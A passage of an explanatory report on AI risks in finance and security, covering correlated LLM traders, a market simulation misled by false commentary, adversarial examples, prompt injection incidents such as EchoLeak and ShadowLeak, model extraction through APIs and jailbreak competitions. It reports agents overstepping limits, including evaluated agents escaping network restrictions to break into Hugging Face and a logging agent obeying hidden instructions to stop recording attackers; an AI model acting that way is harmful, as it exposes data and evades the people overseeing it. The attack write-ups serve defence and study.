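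Correlation could also rise with capability without adding any risk that diversification cannot remove. Suppose each model's remainder combines a response that all models share, with a variance of 1, and its own random inconsistency, also with a variance of 1. The correlation between two such models is 0.5. If better models are more consistent, and the variance of their inconsistency falls to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.8. But the floor, which is the correlation multiplied by the total variance, stays at 1 (0.5 × 2 and 0.8 × 1.25). The paper gives one floor for the whole panel, so it does not establish that the floor is higher for the stronger models.

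The 21 pairs also contain less information than 21 separate observations would, because each model appears in six of them. One unusually weak model could produce much of the trend. An appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the main text refers to seven. If the seven came from this list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, far too few to rule out a company effect. Kim and colleagues found such an effect in their much larger comparison, which also linked accuracy with agreement. The panel adds some support to the idea that better models behave more alike, but it's weak evidence that a bank gains nothing by choosing a model from a different company.

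### A simulated market

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset to see how such agreement affects prices. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one LLM traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The LLM traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The price rose when traders placed more buy orders than sell orders, and fell when they placed fewer.

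The researchers found that the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as LLMs replaced noise traders. When only LLMs traded, the error was smallest for the model that placed the largest orders in response to a given gap between price and true value.

| Model | Order size per $1 of mispricing | Tracking error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction after false commentary |
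|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Flash in the last column) | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

The LLM traders all acted on much the same information, and their agreement helped because that information was good. But the comparison favoured the LLMs, which received an estimate of the true value, while the noise traders ignored that value altogether. Beating random traders in this way does not show whether LLMs would price shares better than human analysts.

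The last column comes from a further experiment. In every round, each LLM trader also received eight pieces of market commentary. In one version the commentary was generic and mixed, and the LLMs still placed every order in the right direction. In the other, all eight pieces falsely claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. If the share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a trader that accepts this commentary values it at about $90, so it sells when it should buy.

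Under the false commentary, each additional LLM trader made the price less accurate. In markets of only LLMs, the tracking error reached five to seven times that of a market of only noise traders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models on both general tests, traded in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result would make sense if more capable models follow clear instructions more faithfully.

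The commentary contained both a false claim and an instruction, so the experiment cannot distinguish traders that believed the claim from traders that followed the instruction. The conditions were also close to the worst case, because every source agreed in every round and no trader in the all-LLM market had done independent research. In a real market, a fund that knew the share was worth $120 could buy it at $90 and profit when the price recovered, and its purchases would help push the price back up. The researchers ran each version of this experiment only three times, and the earlier one five times.

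No run mixed different LLMs, so the simulation doesn't measure how much variety would help. The paper's mathematics suggests that mixing model families would reduce the effect of habits specific to one family, but not the effect of conditions that all traders share, such as a false story that everyone reads. In the simulation, the main shared condition was that all the agents started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of one or the other at similar times. Real firms start with different amounts, so they should be less alike in this respect than the simulated traders.

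### Do language models follow the herd?

In an experiment, two economists working on Federal Reserve research found that LLMs were less prone than people to herding, which means ignoring one's own information and following the market (Hansen and Lee, 2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). This seems at first to be evidence against the concern that AI systems could unsettle markets by acting alike.

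The experiment repeated an earlier one in which the traders were financial professionals. An asset starts with a value of 50, and an event may change this to 0 or 100. Traders act one after another over eight rounds. Informed traders hold a private clue about the value, and later traders can also learn from what earlier ones did. Someone whose clue favors buying may still sell after watching several others sell. If many traders do this, a cascade develops in which trades no longer reveal anyone's private clue.

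The LLMs relied mainly on their private clues rather than market trends, and formed fewer cascades than the professionals. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

However, the result depends partly on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the LLMs to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when following others was likely to be more profitable. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar instructions. Such herding can make prices more accurate, because earlier trades contain information, but the economists note that it could still affect financial stability.

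These findings do not conflict with those of Ross and colleagues, because the two experiments gave the traders different kinds of information. In the herding experiment the clues were private, so traders who relied on them could act differently from one another. In the simulated market every trader received commentary from the same pool, so traders who relied on it acted alike. If 100 agents all read the same analyst's report, for example, they may place the same order even if they ignore one another. A low rate of herding is therefore reassuring only if firms give their models different information.

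Agents might also start to copy one another when markets are under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that if agents defer more to their peers in a crisis, their actions become correlated even without a shared shock. The result doesn't establish whether LLMs actually defer more in a crisis.

Other simulations give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) placed LLMs in a type of market where human traders have often produced bubbles and crashes. The LLMs generally kept prices near the true value, whether they traded with copies of themselves or with different models. Their final portfolios were also more alike than those of human traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with LLM traders can behave in many different ways, that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form, and that models trying to maximise their earnings may make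 prices more volatile.

The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. The Board cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for its absence to affect trading, but it does not show that they make the same trades when it is working.

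Many financial firms have also only begun to use agents. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active use, but 29% were only running pilots, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The uses that the article lists are fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, none of which directly moves share prices.

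### What supervisors can measure

A supervisor judging whether AI could make a sell-off worse would want to know how firms' models react to one another and how they would all behave under stress. The Financial Stability Board says direct indicators of this are not currently available. It proposes three substitutes: the number of firms using each common model or data source, statistical links between AI adoption and price movements, and how much autonomy AI systems have in important markets.

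Each substitute has a weakness. Some firms call a model "internally developed" even if they bought it and then modified it, so two banks could report separate models that share the same foundation. A statistical link between AI use and volatile prices may not show that AI caused the volatility, since firms might adopt AI because their markets were already volatile. Autonomy affects how fast a firm reacts, but a human trader who accepts every AI recommendation can place the same order as an autonomous system a few minutes later.

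Infrequent data collection is another problem. Fewer than half of the authorities in the Board's survey collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Authorities that rely on annual figures can spot a growing dependence on one model, but they will miss it when most firms switch models within a few months. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that monitoring would have to be flexible and forward-looking.

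Nagaraj and Lee argue that even good monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that authorities should limit shared dependence before a crisis. Their strongest results concern irreversible harm and assume that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. This may be true of a payment that leaves the country in seconds. The assumption fits a fall in share prices less well, because buyers can return, as they did in 2010, and an exchange can pause trading while people check the news. A pause helps much less if the fall has already forced firms into bankruptcy.

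The Financial Stability Board has also issued non-binding guidance on how firms should use AI. It published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. The final report contains 12 "sound practices", which firms can adapt to their circumstances and fit into their existing rules on cyber risk and suppliers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). Four concern the governance of the whole organisation, and eight cover an AI system's life from selection to retirement.

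The final version is stricter about agents than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

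Approval triggers could stop one agent from making a disastrous trade, but they are less useful against many agents making similar trades. If 100 firms each require approval only for sales above $10 million, each could sell $5 million of shares in the same company without anyone reviewing the $500 million total. If the trades are large enough to require approval, staff at all the firms may receive a flood of requests at once, much as Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco power cut. A firm can apply all 12 practices and still have no way of knowing what its competitors' agents will do.

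### Which companies supervisors can reach

Most financial rules on AI apply to the bank or insurer that uses a model, and reach the model's developer only through that firm's contracts. This is true of both the Board's sound practices and the approach of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the authority does not plan new rules for AI and expects firms to apply the existing ones. The authority found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems.

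A large bank may be able to negotiate for information about how a developer tests its models, but a small insurer that buys its claims assistant through a vendor is unlikely to get it. The Financial Stability Board found that authorities also have difficulty monitoring AI providers that fall outside financial regulation.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's regime for critical third parties go further. Both allow authorities to designate important technology suppliers and oversee them directly. Designation applies to a particular supplier, so oversight of a cloud company doesn't automatically cover an independent developer whose model runs on its computers. If the developer isn't designated, authorities can ask the cloud company about backups and repair times, but the company may know little about why the model gives a certain answer. If one company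 both runs a cloud and develops models, designating it could let authorities oversee both activities, depending on which services it supplies to financial firms.

Even direct oversight of a developer would address only part of the problem, because these regimes mainly cover operational resilience, which means keeping services running and restoring them after a failure. In the simulated market with false commentary, every model answered normally in every round, so a supervisor who checked only for outages would have found nothing wrong while the price moved further from the asset's true value.

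## How can hackers attack a deployed model?

The models in that market read the false commentary as ordinary text, and nobody had to break into a computer to put it there. A hacker can attack a deployed model in much the same way, with no more access than a customer or the sender of an email has. Some attacks alter an input so that the model misreads it. Others hide instructions in text the model will read, and still others use the model's answers to build a copy of it.

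### Many tiny changes to one input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs that look unchanged to a person but an image classifier puts in a completely different category. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even the simplest kind of classifier can be vulnerable to them.

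A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. The total is a score, and the classifier picks a category according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. In an image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. Suppose an attacker wants a higher score but can change each feature by no more than e. He raises every feature with a positive weight by e and lowers every feature with a negative weight by e. Each change then pushes the score up, so

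change in score = e × (sum of the absolute weights)

With 10,000 features and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. If e is 0.02, the score moves by 2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to see. But in a logistic model, which turns the score into a probability, a shift of 2 can raise a category's probability from 27% to 73%.

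Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each feature moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change the attacker causes. A model can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail on a carefully altered one, and ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the weakness.

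Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. A logistic model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they changed the pixels by 0.25. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits. With the same size of change, a neural network (a model with several layers of simple calculations) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so sending low-confidence cases to a person would have caught few of them.

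The formula is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack still works on these networks, but it is less clear that linearity explains why.

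An attacker also has to know which way to move each feature, which they can calculate directly if they have a copy of the model. An attacker with only an API account can make small changes and keep those that move the model's confidence in the right direction, according to *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine learning. This is harder if the service limits the number of queries or doesn't return precise confidence scores.

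The same chapter questions how much adversarial examples matter in practice. Since the early days of spam filters, spammers have tried to evade them by misspelling suspicious words and adding words common in important messages, but often by trial and error. Almost all the sophisticated attacks, including glasses that fool face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign, come from academics showing that such attacks are possible.

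One reason may be that criminals rarely need an invisible change. Nobody compares a spam message with an innocent original, so the spammer can rewrite it as much as he likes, as long as the reader still understands the offer. A criminal may also control only a few of the features. Someone making a fraudulent insurance claim can choose the amount and the wording, but he can't change the policy's start date or his record of past claims. If he controlled only 100 of the 10,000 features in the example, changes of 0.02 would move the score by only 0.02. A fraud filter's robustness therefore depends heavily on which inputs an outsider can change, and error rates from image tests are a poor guide to it.

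### Why a language model obeys a stranger's email

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an LLM reads, and the LLM follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker only needs to get text into the LLM's input, and doesn't need to know anything about its weights or features.

The attack works because an LLM receives everything as one sequence of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any emails, web pages or documents that the software has fetched to help answer it. The LLM predicts what should come next from the whole sequence. A developer can label an email as untrusted, but the label is only more text in the sequence. Training makes the LLM take some account of such labels but doesn't guarantee that it will.

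In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone can attack another person's AI assistant without access to it, by planting text where the assistant is likely to find it. They were the first to study this problem systematically. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking an LLM was its user, who might, for example, persuade a chatbot to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues compared letting an LLM process planted text to running a stranger's program.

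Researchers demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on test applications they had built with GPT-4. When a user asked Bing Chat about a web page, instructions on the page could change the chatbot's behaviour, even if the user could not see them. The instructions could also arrive in an email, an image, shared code or text the user had copied and pasted. These demonstrations show that the attack can succeed, but they do not measure how often it does.

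Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a name, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that checking the input's format can't reliably stop prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed format.

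A further difficulty is that the same sentence of ordinary language can be data or an instruction, depending on what the user wants. For example, an email might say "Please send the signed contract to our legal team." An assistant asked to summarize the email should report that request, while one asked to deal with the email should carry it out. Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the email alone which the user wants. A firm could forbid its assistant to act on anything in an email, but the assistant would then be much less useful.

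### One email and no click

EchoLeak is the name of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses had added Copilot to their office software. The company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

The attacker needed only an employee's email address. He would send her a message that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. She didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question about her work, it could fetch the email along with internal documents. The instructions then made Copilot gather confidential information and include it in a request that went automatically to the attacker's server. Microsoft had a filter to detect such emails and other safeguards against sending data out, but Aim Security got past all of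 them.

The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot picked out the attacker's email as relevant. It could reach only information that she was allowed to see, which may still be a great deal in a large company.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, unlike the hospitals that had to move to a new version of Epic's sepsis model. But Microsoft's customers had been exposed for about four months to a flaw they didn't know about and could not have repaired. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June, when the flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

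Official ratings of EchoLeak's severity differ. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same score in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure potential harm, not damage done. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused an actual data leak from a production AI system. However, the leak took place in a controlled demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

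Later in 2025, other researchers disclosed a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in a ChatGPT research agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. Invisible instructions in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside web address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about two months after learning of it, and there was no public evidence of victims. Because the data left from OpenAI's own servers, a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not have detected the theft.

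### A calendar invitation, and signs of real attacks

*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. Miggo Security sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation, wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, and gave her a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

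Google has since fixed this flaw too. The attack used a normal calendar function that the user had good reason to want, and it needed no suspicious link or connection to an unknown server. In all three products, the assistant read text from strangers, had access to private data and could put that data where the attacker could see it. Each of these abilities is useful, but an assistant without any one of them would not have leaked the data in this way.

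Researchers are still finding such flaws at a steady rate. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.

Evidence of attacks on real victims is thinner. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French article based on interviews at a security conference in October 2026, describes a company that used AI agents to look for signs of attack in its security logs. Hackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, which the company logged. An agent read the instruction and stopped recording the hackers' activity until it read a later hidden instruction to resume. The hackers reportedly used the agent to avoid detection rather than to steal anything. The story comes from an employee of the security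 vendor Check Point, who doesn't name the company, so it is hard to verify.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents with hidden instructions. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden instructions found on live websites. These instructions are evidence of attempted attacks, but they do not show that any agent obeyed.

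Legitimate companies also plant instructions for AI agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to combat abuse of its service. A business's agent could therefore expose data when it visits a well-known company's service, even if the business has blocked every suspicious website.

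Many assistants now also store notes from one conversation to use in later ones. An attacker who gets a false fact or an instruction into those notes can influence the assistant weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported in November 2026 that this technique still came mainly from researchers and attackers weren't yet using it widely. Such an attack would be much harder to investigate, since the emails and documents from the day of the damage might all be harmless.

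### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy a model by sending it ordinary queries, and simple models require few of them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* shows that someone can recover a logistic model with d features from d + 1 suitable queries if the service returns exact probabilities.

A logistic model calculates a score by adding a constant to the weighted sum of the features, then converts the score into a probability p. An attacker who sees p can recover the score, which is ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant. The attacker can solve for these d + 1 unknowns with d + 1 equations, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others.

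Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income in tens of thousands of dollars and the number of past defaults, and returns the probability that an applicant will repay.

| Query | Income | Defaults | Probability returned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 26.9% | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 37.8% | −0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 11.9% | −2 |

The first query gives the constant, −1. The second shows that each extra $10,000 of income adds 0.5 to the score, and the third shows that each default subtracts 1. The attacker now has the whole model and can work out, without another query, that someone with an income of $60,000 and one default has a score of −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, or a 73% chance of repaying.

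The researchers also tested the method on the commercial services that Amazon and BigML offered in 2016. They copied two logistic models on Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries. On BigML, they copied two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The slowest attack took 35 minutes, and all four copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. At BigML's prices, 4,013 queries would have cost between about 40 cents and $20. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, not customers' models.

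Attackers can copy a model even if the service returns only a category, without a probability, but they need more queries. In experiments on some types of model, copying took up to 100 times as many queries, and the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

A copy also makes adversarial examples much easier to design. The linear classifier in the earlier example had 10,000 features. If it were a logistic model that returned exact probabilities, an attacker could learn every weight with 10,001 queries, which would cost about $5 at Google's minimum 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. The attacker could then design altered inputs on his own computer, and the model's owner wouldn't see them until he used one.

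### What researchers have taken from large language models

An LLM has billions of weights and doesn't reduce to a single equation, so nobody can recover it this way. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered one layer from each of several OpenAI models through the ordinary API, with OpenAI's permission.

To choose its next word or part of a word, an LLM calculates a score for every item in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 items. The last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is called the model's width. If the width is 1,024, after 1,024 sufficiently different answers the scores in every further answer are a combination of scores the attacker has already seen. The attacker can learn the width by counting how many answers it takes to reach that point. The same answers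 also reveal the last layer's weights, apart from a mathematical transformation that the outputs can't determine.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely items. But it also let customers make chosen items more or less likely, and the researchers used this option to work out the missing scores.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
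|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The last three costs in the right-hand column are estimates because the researchers chose not to extract those layers, to protect the models. The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is true only of the cheaper of the two versions.

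One layer is a small part of an LLM. In LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, the corresponding layer has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack matters because two minor API options let a customer obtain weights that a company had kept secret, for less than the price of a meal.

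A competitor can build a working product without an LLM's weights by sending the LLM a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This method is called distillation. The new model will not be identical, but it may do many of the same tasks well. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model.

When one laboratory accuses another of copying its model in this way, outsiders have little evidence by which to judge the claim. The provider can see which accounts sent the questions, but a customer testing a new product may also send thousands of systematic questions, and only the provider has the records that might distinguish copying from testing. Similar answers are also weak evidence. The models from Google and Writer that gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong may have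 a common origin, but that origin could be a licence or a shared source of training data. Stronger evidence would include payment records linking the accounts to the accused company, or copies of the provider's answers in that company's training data.

### Stolen passwords and exposed databases

An attacker can also break into the ordinary software an AI system runs on, rather than attack the model itself. In early 2026, the security company Codewall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. More than 43,000 employees use Lilli for client research and strategy work. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent started with no password or inside knowledge and could read and change the live database within two hours.

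The agent got in through an SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Lilli's developers had separated most incoming data from commands but missed one part of each request. The flaw gave access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it on 1 March.

Codewall sells automated security testing, so it had a commercial reason to make the attack sound dramatic. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks that the flaw was probably serious, but that Codewall overstated what it had demonstrated and blurred the difference between having access to data and taking it. A forensic firm found no evidence that Codewall or anyone else had looked at client information without permission.

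The database also held the instructions that controlled how Lilli answered. An attacker who could change the database could have rewritten them without altering any code, and every employee would then have received advice shaped by the attacker. An ordinary break-in can therefore have the same effect as a prompt injection, but on all users at once and until someone checks the instructions.

Exposed passwords and software flaws also appear in the larger incidents of 2026. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a third-quarter review by OWASP, a software security non-profit. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials (passwords or the digital keys that programs use instead) and application flaws. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production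 machines. In another evaluation, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 got into a security vendor's systems with credentials that one of the vendor's own tools had exposed. A human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses in both cases.

The review describes notable incidents but doesn't compare the total harm from each kind of attack. In the cases described here, most of the confirmed damage came through ordinary security weaknesses. The Hugging Face break-in was part of a wider campaign in which the agents also exploited OpenAI's internal systems. That campaign caused an outage of research infrastructure and forced staff to replace credentials. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, by contrast, have no known victims. On this evidence, a firm that has just installed an AI assistant has at least as much reason to check its passwords and databases as to worry about hidden instructions.

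But the comparison probably understates the risk of prompt injection. Companies have looked for stolen passwords and database break-ins for decades, and these often leave records that an investigator can recognise. A leak through an assistant may leave no trace on the victim's computers, as ShadowLeak showed. Companies have also only recently begun to give agents access to email, payments and customer records, so the number of past victims is a poor guide to how much damage the same attack could do now.

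## How can one attack reach many organisations?

EchoLeak could reveal only what one employee could see, but an attacker could have sent similar emails to people at many of the businesses that used Copilot. The same attack can also reach organisations that use different products. A method that works against one model may work against others, several products may be built on one model that someone has tampered with, or the organisations may share a supplier that holds keys to their data.

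### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can practise on one of their own. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* against models hosted by other companies.

The attacker sends the target model some inputs and records the category it returns for each. He trains his own model, called a substitute, on these inputs and answers. He then uses the substitute to choose further inputs where a small change would affect the answer most, and sends those to the target too. After a few rounds, the substitute's boundaries between categories roughly match the target's. The attacker designs adversarial examples against the substitute, which he can study as much as he likes, and sends them to the target. He doesn't need the target's probabilities, its training data or knowledge of its design.

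A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the examples the researchers made this way. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%, and these two attacks took only 800 queries each. As in the extraction experiments, the researchers attacked only models in their own accounts.

The linear classifier from the previous section helps to explain why a rough substitute is good enough. Changing each of its features by 0.02 in the right direction moved the score by 2. Suppose all the weights are the same size, and the attacker's substitute has the right sign for only 75% of them. Three-quarters of his changes then push the target's score up and a quarter push it down, so the score moves by 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1. In general,

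change in the target's score = (2a − 1) × change with full knowledge

where a is the share of signs that the substitute has right. Even at 60%, the score moves by 0.4, about 20 times as much as random noise of the same size would typically move it. Two models trained for the same task will usually agree on many signs, because both have to learn which features go with which category. Past defaults count against a borrower in any sensible credit model.

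An attack built against one model tends to work on others, which researchers call transferability. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured this in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), using five types of model that classify handwritten digits. When they trained several logistic models on different data, over 94% of the examples that fooled one also fooled another. Attacks often worked across types too. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the examples designed for a logistic model. A neural network was much harder to fool, and misclassified at most 38% of the examples designed for any of the models. When all five types voted on each image, the majority was still wrong on up to 44% of the examples. The changes to the images were large enough for a person to see, so these percentages would probably be lower for subtler attacks.

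Whether an attack on one LLM also works on others depends on the attack's form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks built from one model's internal numbers did not work on other models, whereas earlier research had shown that attacks written as text often do. This difference does little to protect firms that use LLMs, because most outsiders can only send text to the model.

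### Two competitions to break AI agents

The largest test of whether text attacks transfer between agents began as a public competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings.

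*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents and succeeded over 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's average success rate is higher, at 12.7%, apparently because it counts successes per session and a session can contain several attempts. By this measure, prompt injections hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly to the agent. Every model failed repeatedly on every task.

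The researchers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Some attacks also worked on many tasks. One template, with little changed except the harmful request, succeeded on 58% of tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with models from Meta and Cohere.

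The researchers also selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tested them on 19 models. With one attempt per task, the attacks made the models break their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks, and with ten attempts the figure was close to 100% for most models. Two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not included in the competition, so nobody had designed the attacks for them. An organisation that moves to a new model therefore cannot assume that attackers will have to design new attacks.

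A follow-up competition was harder because, in most scenarios, attackers had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

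| Model that the attacks had beaten | How often the same attacks worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats the most robust model is likely to work on a weaker backup model too, but attacks tested only on a weak model pose little threat to the strongest ones. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), when an injection had succeeded against GPT-5 on a task, other models also failed on that task 82.5% of the time on average. Part of that figure may reflect how often the other models fail overall, since a model that fails on most tasks will also fail on most of the tasks GPT-5 fails on.

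The top row of the table is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made transfer look more common. But attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Even on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, repeated attacks are reported only to have worked at least half the time. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is therefore not far from the success rate an attacker might expect from repeating an attack on the same model.

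One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so one person's idea can evidently reach products from several companies. But the participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to trigger, while a criminal would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that use a single message.

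The models in these competitions date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that succeeded on their models, and they can use these to improve later versions. It has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and has since started a larger one against agents in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

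Attacks do not transfer perfectly, even between nearly identical models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared small models trained separately with the same recipe. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. The correlation between two such models' vulnerability to individual prompts was 0.81, which is high but leaves many prompts that work better on one model than on the other. Retraining a model could therefore stop some known attacks and make others work, even if its developer changed nothing on purpose.

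### Planting a fault before anyone buys the model

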